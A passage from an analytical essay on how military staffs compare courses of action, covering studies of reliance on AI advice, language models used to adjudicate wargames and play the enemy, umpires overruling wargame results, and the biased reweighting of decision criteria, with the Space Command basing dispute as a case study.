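The third experiment, with 336 people, offered second opinions only on request, and most people never asked for one. Under-reliance still rose across the groups that had the option. Among the 31 people who asked, and whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance was 47 percent, compared with 61 percent among similar people without the option. Their under-reliance was not significantly higher. This is the study's most promising result but also its least certain, because it concerns a few people who chose to ask.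 It suggests that a staff might do better to seek a rival plan when an officer has a specific doubt than to attach one to every draft, although a staff that likes the draft may never have a doubt that prompts it to seek one.

### An AI that argues against the favorite

Ma and colleagues also tested a devil's advocate, which highlighted only the evidence against the participant's first answer, even when that answer matched the AI's. It suggested another category to consider but gave no evidence for it.

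With the less accurate AI, the devil's advocate led to less over-reliance than a plain recommendation. But it increased under-reliance, and people's final answers were less accurate than when the AI laid out both sides. With the more accurate AI, the devil's advocate led to more under-reliance than a recommendation and less over-reliance than the two-sided design, although the over-reliance result rests on the only two items the AI got wrong.

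This is roughly what one would expect from a critic who objects to everything. The criticism is little evidence of whether the choice is wrong, and people who started with the right answer may abandon it. A planning staff would learn more by asking for the strongest objection to each plan, so that it can compare the favorite's weaknesses with those of its rivals.

The devil's advocate in that study only highlighted words, but a language model can join a discussion. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a language model played devil's advocate in group decisions. One junior member said afterward that it made them feel less alone in disagreeing. That could help in a headquarters, where a captain may hesitate to criticize a plan a colonel likes. But junior members described the model's effect on the group's decisions as subtle, and some wondered whether it was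 worth the effort.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a larger experiment with a much clearer result. In it, 138 groups of three did a hiring exercise in which each member had some information that the others lacked. Of the groups with a language model in the chat, 56.5 percent agreed on the best candidate, compared with 32.6 percent of those without help. The model wasn't told who the best candidate was, but it summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate.

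The exercise resembles staff work, where logistics and intelligence officers also know different things about each plan. It doesn't establish that devil's advocacy caused the improvement, since the summaries and encouragement may have produced most of it by bringing out private information. Some of the improvement could also come from groups that would otherwise have failed to agree on a candidate. The experiment didn't test over-reliance, because the model recommended no candidate, but it does suggest that a language model can help a group compare options without proposing one.

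### Would officers behave the same way?

Most of these participants were members of the public doing short online tasks, as is typical of the field. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that 20 of 22 studies relied on lay users or crowd workers.

Professionals may do somewhat better than laypeople when an AI is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, 66 percent of the tutors' answers were wrong, compared with 75.5 percent of the online workers'. When the AI gave only its reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

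The closest military evidence concerns identifying targets rather than choosing a course of action. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a May 2025 experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, identified targets with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. It found some evidence that the cadets judged the benefits and risks of AI better than similar members of the public. However, whether an object is a target is a question of fact, and cadets have little planning experience.

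A search found no experiments that had officers or planners compare AI-made courses of action and measured both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Unpublished trials may exist. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature such systems are.

The published military trials mostly measure speed and output. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* gives more detail on the 2025 Air Force trial at Nellis, where operators from the United States, Canada and Britain used tools from seven development teams. The trial's viability figures compare the best machine system, at 97 percent, with typical human performance, at 48 percent. One operator who began as a skeptic came to see the AI's output as "a solid starting point". Her growing trust may have been justified, but anchoring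 on the AI's drafts could also explain it.

An AI may produce too many plans for people to compare. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 ranked solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 for each problem. An Air Force researcher told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that such systems let battle managers "consider more options faster". Nobody can seriously consider 300 plans in a few minutes, so operators would look at those near the top, and the ranked list would work much like a recommendation even though it appears to offer a wide choice.

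The Air Force held another experiment in May 2026. Host (2026) reports in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* that the analysis was still under way in July, and that the early claims were again about faster decisions and more viable options.

Researchers could test this by reusing the two plans from the 1992 Fort Leavenworth experiment and having an AI recommend the northern plan to half the teams and the southern plan to the rest. Within each half, some teams would see only the recommended plan's merits, and others would see the case for and against both plans. The expert panel preferred the southern plan, so by its standard the two errors would be following a northern recommendation and rejecting a southern one. Researchers could count the teams that made each error. The teams' written reasons would show whether they had noticed the danger at the river.

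## Does wargaming each option test it or confirm it?

A list of a plan's pros and cons leaves out any danger that nobody thought to write down. In a wargame, someone plays the enemy and tries to defeat the plan, which is more likely to expose those dangers. This probably makes the wargame the best opportunity in the procedure to dislodge an early favorite. But staffs also use the wargame to improve their plans, and the plan that gets the most attention may win partly for that reason.

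### One turn, step by step

In a full wargame, one group carries out the friendly plan, a red cell plays the enemy, and a white cell adjudicates, or decides what happens when the two sides meet. Under the U.S. Army's 2016 manual, a headquarters fills these roles from its own staff. The operations officer plays the friendly commander, the intelligence officer plays the enemy commander, and the chief of staff or executive officer runs the game as an unbiased controller.

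Before play, the staff lists the friendly forces, reviews its assumptions and picks the critical events, such as a river crossing, that directly affect the mission. It then plays each event as a cycle of action, reaction and counteraction. In the manual's sample turn:

1. **Action:** a friendly task force attacks an enemy company at an objective called Sword.
2. **Reaction:** a second enemy company, at an objective called Club, counterattacks.
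3. **Counteraction:** another friendly task force suppresses the second company with fire.

The staff records the forces it used, the timing of the event (from one to four hours after the operation began), and the points at which the commander will have to make a decision. It also records what the commander needs to find out, in this case the location of an enemy armored reserve.

The wargame notes later supply the scores in the decision matrix. Time taken counts toward a criterion such as speed, and an unexpected enemy reserve should lower the score on risk. But the sample worksheet has no column for losses or for who won the fight. Strengths and weaknesses go under "remarks", where the sample entry is "none". A weakness that appears during the wargame may therefore never reach the matrix unless someone chooses to record it.

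### How a live opponent can dislodge a favorite

The manual tells staffs not to compare courses of action during the wargame, because comparison is the next step. It also warns officers against defending a plan because they wrote it, or gathering facts to support a premature conclusion. Wargaming each plan separately keeps attention on what happens to that plan. It may limit predecisional distortion, since nobody is openly tracking which plan is ahead. But the rule can't remove a preference officers already have, and the manual says the people who developed the plans should take part.

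The enemy player is the main protection against a wargame that merely confirms an option. The Marine Corps Association's *What if…?* describes a red cell that "thinks and acts with an independent will". The Army expects the intelligence officer to play the enemy realistically and try to win.

In the earlier river example, the AI-made draft and both alternatives assumed that the far bank would support the weight of tanks. An officer scoring the draft at a desk could give it a good mark for risk without thinking about the bank. In a wargame, the intelligence officer might ask where the lead tanks are an hour after the crossing starts, because the enemy will shell them then. Somebody then has to put the tanks on the map, and the engineer may point out that they are stuck in mud. Since all three plans have the same fault, the staff needs a new one, which the manual allows it to develop at this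 stage.

This fits Fallesen and colleagues' finding that teams distinguished better between two plans when they looked for reasons one might fail. But a search found no experiment that measured whether wargaming weakens anchoring on a first plan.

An enemy player from the same staff also knows too much. The intelligence officer has usually seen the friendly plan, so a plan that relies on surprise may do worse in the game than in the field. One remedy is to tell the enemy player only what enemy scouts and sensors would have seen by each turn.

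### How the favorite gets an easier game

Appleget, Kline and Burks point out in *Revamping Wargaming Education for the U.S. Department of Defense* that playing three friendly plans against both the most likely and the most dangerous enemy plan takes six wargames. They estimate that combatant commands (the top U.S. regional and functional headquarters) run one at best, the commander's favorite against the most likely enemy plan. They give no survey to support this estimate. All three are arguing for more wargaming education, and they teach at the Naval Postgraduate School, which runs wargaming courses.

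If a staff wargames only its favored plan, it has evidence from play about that plan and only desk estimates for the others. This could hurt the favorite, because its faults are the only ones the staff has found. More often it probably helps, because staffs repair the faults they find. Suppose the staff learns in the first turn that the northern crossing needs more engineers, and adds them. If the southern crossing has the same problem but gets only a brief discussion, the matrix will compare a repaired plan with an unrepaired one.

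The choice of enemy plan can also help the preferred option. A friendly plan written to beat the most likely enemy plan should do well against it, so wargaming against the most dangerous one may reveal more. Staffs have also begun using AI to choose the enemy plan. Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2026) describes a student group with no intelligence officer that used AI to help pick the most likely of five enemy plans. If the same model had also drafted the friendly plan, one error about the enemy could affect both the plan and its test.

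The choice of wargaming method can also make the test unequal. The Army's "belt" method divides the battlefield into strips and wargames all the forces that affect each one. Its "box" method examines one critical area and assumes that units can handle most situations elsewhere. Both are legitimate, but a plan wargamed only with the box method isn't tested on the rest of the battlefield.

The staff may also change the criteria after the wargame. If the favored option turns out to use little fuel, someone may suggest adding fuel economy to the matrix. A wargame can reveal a consideration that matters, so banning new criteria would be too strict. But the staff should record when it added the criterion and which result prompted it, then compare the rankings with and without it.

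### When umpires overrule the result

The best-known example of an overruled wargame is the Japanese navy's rehearsal for its 1942 attack on Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. According to a postwar history of the battle by two Japanese officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, dice rolls in the game had American bombers from the island sink two Japanese carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, the game's director, reduced the hits so that only one carrier sank, and that ship then returned to play for the next operation. Weeks later, the navy lost four carriers in the real battle.

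This is a less clear case of officers ignoring a warning than it is often made out to be. Bombers based on Midway hit none of the Japanese carriers in the battle, and dive bombers from American carriers did the fatal damage, so Ugaki may have been right that the dice exaggerated the threat from the island. Historians, notably Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully in *Shattered Sword* (2005), have also shown that Fuchida is unreliable on important parts of the battle. Still, Ugaki was poorly placed to be neutral because he was chief of staff of the headquarters whose plan he was umpiring. Bringing the sunken carrier back also made it easier to move on without asking what its loss would mean.

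The second famous case, Millennium Challenge 2002, was a large U.S. exercise that combined simulation with live forces to test new ways of fighting, not to compare courses of action. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side and opened with a surprise attack by missiles and small boats that sank much of the American fleet in the simulation. The controllers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. Van Riper later gave up his role, complaining that the controllers were restricting his forces.

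The organizers replied that many troops were waiting to train and that stopping after the first attack would have wasted the exercise. Critics have also questioned whether the simulation treated the attack realistically. Restarting was reasonable for training, but it didn't invalidate the result of the first attack. The later restrictions are harder to defend in a test, and the sponsoring command acknowledged in its own report that these restrictions ended up scripting the American victory.

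In both cases, the umpires may have had good reasons to continue play. A planning staff can also continue play without losing the evidence if it records the original result next to the amended one.

### More turns with a language model

Staffs play few wargames partly because they are slow. In November 2025, the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth had 32 students wargame a Pacific campaign with a language model adjudicating. According to DVIDS, they played nine turns in a day, at about 20 minutes each, whereas games with dice average about two turns a day.

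*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, a fuller account in Small Wars Journal by the instructors and students involved, describes how a turn worked. Students entered each unit's task and location in a spreadsheet. The model then produced 800 to 1,200 words on the fighting, losses, new positions and supplies, and officers met for 60 to 90 seconds to question and correct it. A text of that length takes about four minutes to read, so the check was short even if they had read it beforehand.

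The most convincing result came in the sixth turn, when the model flagged a fuel shortage at a staging base that the students planning supply had missed. A wargame should expose this kind of fault. The students using AI also identified 40 percent more risks and branch plans than those without it, though the account doesn't give the counting method.

The number of turns is less useful for judging whether each plan got an equal test. Small Wars Journal reports that the two groups completed nine turns "in total", across primary and alternate plans, in under three hours. If nine is the combined total, each group played four or five turns, compared with one or two for the groups working by hand. If each group also played two plans, each plan got little more than two turns on average. Neither account gives the split, so the primary plans could have had most of the turns.

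The account also counts hundreds of simulated repetitions within each turn and equates the nine turns with 900 played by hand. Repetition can show how much luck matters, but as with Thunderforge's overnight simulations, every run shares the model's assumptions.

A search found no independent evaluation of the exercise. The claim that observers found the plans comparable to those of an experienced headquarters comes from people who built or ran the system. A paper about AI wargaming on Scale AI's website argues that senior leaders lack "credible proof" of which tools improve the quality of courses of action, even though Scale AI sells such tools.

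### When the wording decides the battle

*Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes another trial at the staff college, in which officers tested two plans differently. For the first plan, they gave the model a detailed prompt that listed every friendly action. The results kept favoring the friendly side, and people often had to intervene. For the second, they ran two copies of the model, one with the detailed prompt and one with a short prompt that gave only the main effort and key tasks. They judged the short prompt's results much more realistic.

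The officers were exploring a tool, so changing the prompt partway through was sensible. In a real comparison, however, the first plan could have won because of how someone had typed it in. An AI-drafted plan might get this advantage by accident, since it is likely to be more detailed than the other plans.

In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies fought more than five defending companies. The model's result left the friendly side with 75 percent of its combat power and the enemy with 40 percent, which the staff officers thought was too optimistic. When they asked why, the model's output attributed the result to the available artillery and aircraft. The officers had assumed these would have little effect, so they reran the turn with weaker support.

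| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The officers concluded that the model's first answer had been sound. In the reruns, its answers moved in a sensible direction when the inputs changed, and the exchange revealed an assumption the staff hadn't noticed. But the reruns don't establish that 75 percent was the right figure, because no one checked it against anything outside the model. A writer in War on the Rocks objects more generally that wargamers usually don't need greater precision to have better games.

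A single answer from a model can also be partly due to chance. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had language models judge 378 player actions from nine games twice each. The models set how hard each action was, and the same die roll decided both times whether it succeeded. Between 3 and 6 percent of outcomes changed on the second judging when a model could only adjust a difficulty set by a rulebook, compared with 14 to 16 percent when it set the difficulty freely.

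At those rates, small differences between plans mean little. If a wargame has ten rulings, each with a 15 percent chance of changing on a second judging, the chance that at least one changes is about 80 percent. At 5 percent per ruling, it is about 40 percent. These figures assume that the rulings change independently. Epstein's preprint used scripted players in a crisis game about AI, so the rates for a river crossing could be quite different. The study also measured consistency rather than accuracy, and a rulebook can give the same wrong answer every time.

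### Can a model play the enemy?

A language model playing the enemy has no career to risk by beating a colonel's plan. In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), a wargaming practitioner judges that models now play a "decent (not perfect)" red cell, but warns that they rely heavily on the framing they are given. A prompt that describes the friendly plan as well designed could therefore produce a timid enemy.

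*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts formed 48 teams, and each model simulated similar teams in separate games. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. The newer models were further from the experts on this measure, but matching people isn't the same as playing well, and the game was designed to have no best move.

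Two other findings matter more for a red cell. The simulated players hardly disagreed, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". Giving the players extreme characters, such as "pacifist" or "aggressive sociopath", also made no significant difference to what they did. A staff that asked such a model to play a reckless enemy commander might therefore see much the same behavior as without that instruction. However, these models are now old, and they were playing the American side.

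The choice of model can matter too. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models played 320 abstract games of conflict. GPT-5's games ended in war 96 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent on average across all four models. When the players knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. A wargame with an announced last turn might likewise lead a model to risk everything near the end, though nobody has tested this in a staff wargame. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, altered the models' decisions. If one plan faces an aggressive run and its rival faces a cautious one, the results are weak evidence of which plan is better.

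Contests between officers and AI may soon provide better evidence. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, 2026) lists an announced tournament between service members and AI.

### Giving every plan the same test

A staff can make the wargames fairer by setting a few conditions before the first turn and keeping a record that the commander can check.

| Keep equal for every plan | What to record |
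|---|---|
| The enemy plans it faces | Which plan met which enemy plan, and who chose them |
| Turns and playing time | The number of turns and minutes each plan received |
| Permission to revise | The result before and after each repair |
| Adjudication | The prompt or rules used, and every ruling that someone overturned |
| Criteria | Any criterion added after play, with the reason |

When each option is wargamed against the same enemy plans, the enemy should start each game with the same forces, aims and knowledge, and then react freely. If the enemy instead repeated the same moves, defending the northern bridge wherever the attack came, the southern crossing would look misleadingly good.

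Repairs to a plan need the most care, because improving plans is one of the main purposes of wargaming. A reasonable rule would be to play every plan once as written, allow the same time to repair each one, and play it again against the same enemy plans. The commander should know if the favorite needed six repairs and its rival needed one, even if both worked in the end. Any extra engineers or fuel must come from the list of forces available to every plan, which the Army already requires staffs to keep constant.

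Faster play makes this practical. Six wargames of three turns each would take nine days at two turns a day, but only six hours at 20 minutes a turn. A second round after repairs would double both figures. A staff with only two hours could play one turn of each game, choosing the moment when each plan seems most likely to fail. The staff would learn less about its favorite plan than if it spent all six turns on that plan, but it would have some evidence about every plan.

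Staff should count overturned rulings separately for each plan. In the November exercise, officers repeatedly corrected the model, for example by making enemy missiles deadlier when it underestimated them. Many of these corrections were probably needed, because earlier versions had favored the friendly side to an "unacceptable" degree, according to Small Wars Journal. But if officers overturn five losses for the favored plan and none for the others, the commander has good reason to ask for a replay with a different umpire.

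## Do staffs adjust the weights to justify a plan they already favour?

A staff that keeps perfect wargame records can still tilt the comparison afterward, because it must decide how much weight to give each result. Changing a weight takes seconds and can reverse a close ranking without anyone misstating a fact.

Military teachers warn against adjusting the weights to justify a favoured plan, but it is much less clear how often staffs do it. The most relevant experiments are about hiring, and in them people changed their minds about what a job required once they had a candidate they preferred. Many of them probably thought they were being fair, so a rule against cheating wouldn't have helped much.

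### Warnings in the manuals

The U.S. Army War College's campaign planning handbook has warned staffs against manipulating criteria to suit a "favorite COA" and advised them to set weights before the comparison starts. The handbook isn't official doctrine, so staffs aren't required to follow its advice.

The U.S. Army's 2016 manual, FM 6-0, tells planners to "carefully avoid reaching conclusions from a quantitative analysis of subjective weights". It also observes that officers often change their minds about the weights while they examine the plans closely, and that this can change which plan ranks first. A careful reader might take that as a reason to distrust the totals, but a staff that already favors a plan could equally take it as permission to keep adjusting the weights.

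The manual gives little guidance on what to do when a weight changes. Its list of topics for the decision briefing includes any changes to the plans after the wargame, but not changes to the weights. A commander could therefore receive a briefing that covers every topic on the list without learning that the weights had changed.

These passages are no longer the Army's current rules, because the U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) superseded the chapter that contains them.

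In *Cognitive Biases in Military Decision Making* (2007), Janser, then an Army lieutenant colonel, found that the planning manuals of the time mentioned bias only in general terms, without naming specific biases or giving specific ways to reduce them. The 2016 text is more specific about where judgment can go wrong, but a staff officer would still struggle to turn it into a procedure.

### How often does it happen?

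A warning about staffs adjusting the weights is weak evidence of how common the practice is, since it shows that somebody was worried about it. Janser called for research into which biases officers have and how strong those biases are, which suggests he saw a gap in the evidence.

The 1992 Fort Leavenworth experiment comes closest to measuring whether staffs adjust the weights to justify a plan they already favour. However, its researchers only suspected teams of skewing their scores, and they didn't track whether anyone changed a weight to keep a favoured plan from losing.

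In *Many Analyses of Alternatives Have Not Provided a Robust Assessment of Weapon System Options* (2009), Congress's auditors reported that these studies, done before buying weapons, had often simply validated a concept the sponsor had already picked. Most of the programs they reviewed had either skipped the study or compared a narrow range of options. This resembles the throwaway problem more than weight tuning, since a sponsor whose favorite has no serious rivals doesn't need to adjust the weights.

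Observers at the Army's training centers could measure how often staffs adjust the weights to suit a plan they already prefer without much extra work, because they already watch staffs plan. Janser wanted the centers to have an observer trained in applied psychology. That person could record the weights when the commander issues guidance, after the wargame, and at the decision briefing, noting each time which plan the staff preferred.

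A single changed weight would not prove that a staff was justifying a plan it already favoured. But if fifty staffs changed their weights for reasons unrelated to their favoured plans, the changes should hurt the favoured plan about as often as they helped it. If the changes helped it in forty of the fifty cases, the Army would have good reason to look closer. The explanation could still be innocent, because experienced officers may have sound reasons for preferring a plan before they can express those reasons as weights.

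### Redefining what the job requires

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, studied how people adjust their standards to fit a candidate. Participants judged an applicant for police chief who was either streetwise with little formal education or well educated with little experience on the street. The applicant had a man's name in some files and a woman's in others.

Participants' view of the job changed, but they didn't see the man and the woman as having different strengths. They rated education as more important to success as a police chief when the male applicant had it than when he lacked it. In another of the three experiments, the job was professor of women's studies, and participants favoured the woman.

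Uhlmann and Cohen then had some participants commit to their hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that redefining the job helped produce the preference, rather than only serving as an excuse afterwards.

Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) found something similar in the six studies of *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*. In one, men chose a manager for a construction company from candidates who included one with more education and another with more industry experience. They tended to prefer the male candidate whichever advantage he had, and to treat that advantage as the important one. "Casuistry" here means finding an acceptable reason for a choice that has a less acceptable cause.

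A staff could easily do the same with an AI-made draft. If the draft gets the brigade across the river quickly but with more casualties, officers who like it may say that tempo decides river crossings. If the draft had been slow and safe, the same officers might have said that the brigade can't risk losing a battalion at the river. Both are respectable military arguments, so a commander who hears either one learns little about how the officer arrived at it.

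These experiments differ from planning in a headquarters. Participants had a preference about gender, whereas officers might prefer a plan because they read it first or because their colonel likes it. Most officers must also defend their weights to colleagues who know the subject. But a preference about gender doesn't seem necessary for the effect, because Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak found a similar shift in their experiments on employment decisions. The size of the effect among officers is unknown.

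Committing to criteria first worked when participants chose them before learning the fact that would have biased them. A staff that sets its weights after reading a draft has not met that condition, even if it sets them long before the formal comparison.

### Poor weights without a favorite

A staff that favours no plan can still end up with weights it wouldn't defend. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) separates mistakes in thinking from biases that come from wanting a particular result. Adjusting weights to justify a favoured plan belongs to the second group, but several of the mistakes in thinking also affect weights.

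Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt showed in 1988 that people give a criterion more total weight when it is split into several parts, an effect called the splitting bias. An officer who would give "supply" a weight of 2 might give fuel, ammunition and repairs a weight of 1 each, for a total of 3. Whoever writes the list of criteria can therefore influence the result before anyone discusses weights. If a draft plan includes a detailed timeline, speed may become three criteria because the draft has made its parts easy to name.

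People setting weights also pay too little attention to how much the options differ. In a 1993 study, von Nitzsch and Weber found that people adjusted their weights too little when the range of outcomes changed. The officers who tried the Army's 1978 scoring program had the same trouble.

Anchoring can also affect the weights directly. Some methods give the least important criterion a low number and work up, while others give the most important one 100 and work down. Either starting number can bias the ones that follow. The U.S. Army's 2016 procedure adds another anchor because the commander starts from the chief of staff's estimates. A commander who sees 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2 on a slide will probably change one or two of those numbers and leave the rest. Writing down their own weights before seeing the chief of staff's would take about five minutes.

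None of these mistakes necessarily helps the favored plan, but a staff may correct them selectively. An officer who notices that splitting supply into three criteria has hurt the preferred plan will rightly point it out, but the staff may search less carefully for the same mistake when it helps that plan.

### Choosing a headquarters for Space Command

A well-documented dispute over weighted criteria in the American military concerns where to put the headquarters of Space Command, which the United States set up in August 2019 to oversee military space operations. The command has worked out of Colorado Springs since January 2020. The Air Force restarted the search for a permanent site in March 2020, used weighted criteria to compare the candidates, and announced in January 2021 that it preferred Redstone Arsenal in Huntsville, Alabama.

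Critics alleged that President Trump had steered the choice. Stars and Stripes (2022) reports that he later boasted on a radio show that he had made the decision. Congress required two reviews, which came out within a month of each other in 2022.

The Pentagon's Inspector General found that the Air Force had followed the relevant policies. But according to C4ISRNET's *Government watchdog finds major flaws in US Space Command basing process* (2022), the Inspector General also questioned the rules themselves and whether the process had led to the right decision.

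The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was more critical. GAO's *U.S. Space Command* (2022) compared the process with 21 best practices for analyzing alternatives, grouped under four qualities: comprehensive, well documented, unbiased and credible. The process fell short on three. CPR News' *Space Command is to move from Colorado to Alabama* (2022) reports that the Air Force fully or substantially met only 7 of the 21 practices.

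The worst ratings were for credibility. The Air Force gave no confidence levels, made no life-cycle cost estimates and had no independent review, according to Federal News Network. Potomac Officers Club's *GAO says US Air Force process for choosing USSPACECOM HQ inadequate* adds that the Air Force did no sensitivity analysis. Without one, outsiders could not easily tell whether Huntsville led under every sensible set of weights or only under the set the Air Force used.

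| Claim | What the two reviews found |
|---|---|
| Huntsville led in the Air Force's own analysis | GAO said the choice was consistent with that analysis |
| The Air Force broke a law or policy | Neither review identified a violation |
| The process looked biased | GAO found that its shortfalls created an appearance of bias |
| The president made the choice | Officials gave GAO conflicting accounts |
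| Someone changed the weights so that Huntsville would win | Neither review concluded this |

In the last two rows, the allegations went further than the findings. An appearance of bias means the process couldn't rule bias out, which is a serious fault in a public decision but doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the scoring.

The Air Force then repeated its evaluation. In a 2025 follow-up, GAO found that the new evaluation included some elements of 11 best practices but still had shortfalls. In March 2024, the Air Force also strengthened its process for future basing decisions, as GAO had recommended.

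Alabama Political Reporter's *Report Huntsville was the clear choice for Space Command again and again* (2025) quotes GAO's finding that the Air Force told a House committee on June 30, 2023, that it still preferred Huntsville under the "previously approved decision criteria". A month later, the Pentagon announced that President Biden had selected Colorado Springs. In September 2025, President Trump announced that Space Command's headquarters would go to Huntsville and said that Colorado's use of mail-in voting had been a big factor.

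Getting the same answer again under the same criteria suggests that the first scoring wasn't a fluke or an arithmetic error, but it can't show that the criteria and weights were fair. If they had favored Huntsville from the start, every repetition would have favored it too.

The case also shows why a powerful decision maker may not need to adjust the weights. Biden chose Colorado Springs without changing the Air Force's ranking, so anyone could see that his choice differed from it and ask why. If the Air Force had reweighted its criteria until Colorado Springs won, the record would not have shown that difference. A commander who prefers the second-ranked plan should likewise choose it openly, because the staff can then keep its comparison honest and the commander has to explain the choice.

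### When a staff should change its weights

Commanders may overrule the matrix, which is sensible because five criteria can't cover everything an experienced officer knows about a battle. Changing the weights can also be sensible, because a wargame should teach the staff something about what matters.

Most of what a staff learns from a wargame should change the scores rather than the weights. If the northern crossing uses twice as much fuel as expected, the northern plan should get a worse score for fuel. The weight on fuel should go up only if the staff has learned that fuel itself matters more, for example because the enemy can cut the resupply road for a day. That discovery affects every plan, and the staff should be able to explain it without mentioning which plan is ahead.

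Officers can test a proposed change to the weights by asking whether they would still make it if the other plan were in the lead. This helps, but it is a weak safeguard because people who have a favorite are poor judges of their own bias. It would work better to ask someone who doesn't know the current ranking whether the change is justified. For example, suppose the operations officer tells a logistics officer who hasn't seen the totals only that "the resupply road may be closed until noon". If the logistics officer agrees that fuel now matters more, the change has some independent support.

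Honest officers also weight criteria differently because of their jobs. A logistics officer may care most about supply, and an intelligence officer about surprise. The staff can rank the plans under each officer's weights and show the commander where the rankings differ. Averaging the two sets of weights might hide a disagreement that the commander ought to settle.

### Fixing the weights first

Precommitment means fixing the criteria and weights before anyone has seen the options or their scores. Because of the hiring experiment, it is the best supported of the remedies. It also takes little effort. The commander writes down the weights, someone notes the time, and the staff uses those weights.

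A good weight for a criterion depends on how much the plans differ on that criterion, which nobody knows before the plans exist. A commander might reasonably give casualties a very large weight when the plans differ by two hundred casualties and a small one when they differ by two. Weights that a commander fixes too early may therefore need changing for good reasons, but each change gives the staff another chance to favour the plan they already prefer.

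A commander can avoid this problem by setting a rate of exchange instead of a weight. Suppose the commander writes, before any plan exists, that saving an hour is worth up to three more expected casualties. Later, the crossing is estimated to take 4 hours with 30 expected casualties under plan A, and 6 hours with 20 under plan B. Plan A saves two hours, which justifies at most six more expected casualties, but it adds ten, so B is better. At a rate of eight casualties an hour, A would be better, and at five they would tie. The rate still applies if a third plan is added or the gap between the plans grows.

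Many officers would be uncomfortable writing down a rate of exchange between time and lives, and some criteria, such as simplicity, are hard to express this way. The rate may also change. An hour's delay could matter little until dawn and ruin the operation afterward, so the commander would need to state the deadline too. But a weighted matrix already trades time against lives, and stating the rate makes that trade visible.

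Brender's method for comparing plans by their risks has some of the benefits of precommitment. Planners list the risks to the operation during mission analysis, before they develop any plans, and later choose two to four of the highest risks, preferably three, as the criteria. They then measure how far each plan reduces each risk. This leaves less room to bias the scores, because a planner has to show, for example, that artillery would suppress enemy air defenses for sixty minutes and a deception for only thirty.

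A planner could choose weights that favour a particular plan, since Brender's only rule is that risks to the mission outweigh risks to the force. He mentions making one criterion "twice or three times as important" as another. Suppose a staff ranks two plans on one mission risk and two force risks. The first plan is better on the mission risk, and the second is better on both force risks. The second plan wins if the mission risk has one and a half times the weight of each force risk, the plans tie at twice the weight, and the first plan wins at three times, all of which Brender's rule allows.

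Precommitting to weights gives false assurance if the commander has already read an AI's plan. A fast draft may have convinced them that speed matters most, and the fixed weights would then preserve that preference. This might be worse than no precommitment, because the staff could truthfully say that it never changed a weight.

Commanders can avoid this by writing down their weights or exchange rates when the order arrives, before anyone asks a model for a draft. If a draft has already circulated, someone who hasn't seen it could provide a second set of weights as a check. The U.S. Army's 2016 manual encourages commanders to consult subordinate commanders before deciding, because they are closer to the operation. One of them could set the weights in ten minutes, given only the mission and the list of criteria. If both sets produce the same winner, seeing the draft early probably did little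 to distort the commander's weights. If they don't, the two commanders can discuss where their weights differ.

### A dated record of changes

Weights will sometimes need to change, so a staff should record the time and reason for each change. According to the manual, frequent minor changes to the commander's guidance waste the staff's time, and effective commanders avoid changing it unless the situation has changed significantly. The same standard would suit changes to the weights.

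Here is how a log might look for the Army's sample matrix, with invented reasons:

| Time | Change | Reason | Leader before | Leader after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0900 | Commander sets the weights before any plan exists | Planning guidance | None | None |
| 1500 | Mass goes from 2 to 3 | Enemy reserve can reach the objective two hours sooner than expected | COA 2 | Tie |
| 1640 | Civil control goes from 1 to 2 | "The town matters more than we thought" | Tie | COA 1 |

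The 1500 entry gives a fact that anyone can check, but the 1640 entry is vague. It was made after the staff knew the plans were tied, and it decided the result. It may still be right, but the log gives the commander reason to ask what the staff learned about the town between 1500 and 1640.

The column of reasons is probably the least reliable part of the log. In the hiring studies, people easily found acceptable reasons for choices that had other causes, and a staff under pressure could fill in the whole column just before the briefing. It is harder to misrepresent which course of action was leading before and after each change. The log should also name the person who made the change and note whether they had seen the totals.

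The most contested question in the Space Command case was who made the decision, which shows why a record should name the people responsible as well as give the reasons. The Air Force documented its general rationale in a memorandum and supporting papers, but the officials GAO interviewed still couldn't agree on who had made the decision, according to Stars and Stripes.

### Scorers who don't know the favorite

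A log shows suspicious changes to the weights after they are made. Hiding which plan is ahead might prevent some of them, because an officer who doesn't know can't adjust the weights to favour it. Shuffling the plans' labels could reduce distorted scores, but it doesn't stop officers from adjusting the weights. Whoever proposes a change to the weights should therefore see the wargame's findings but not the totals.

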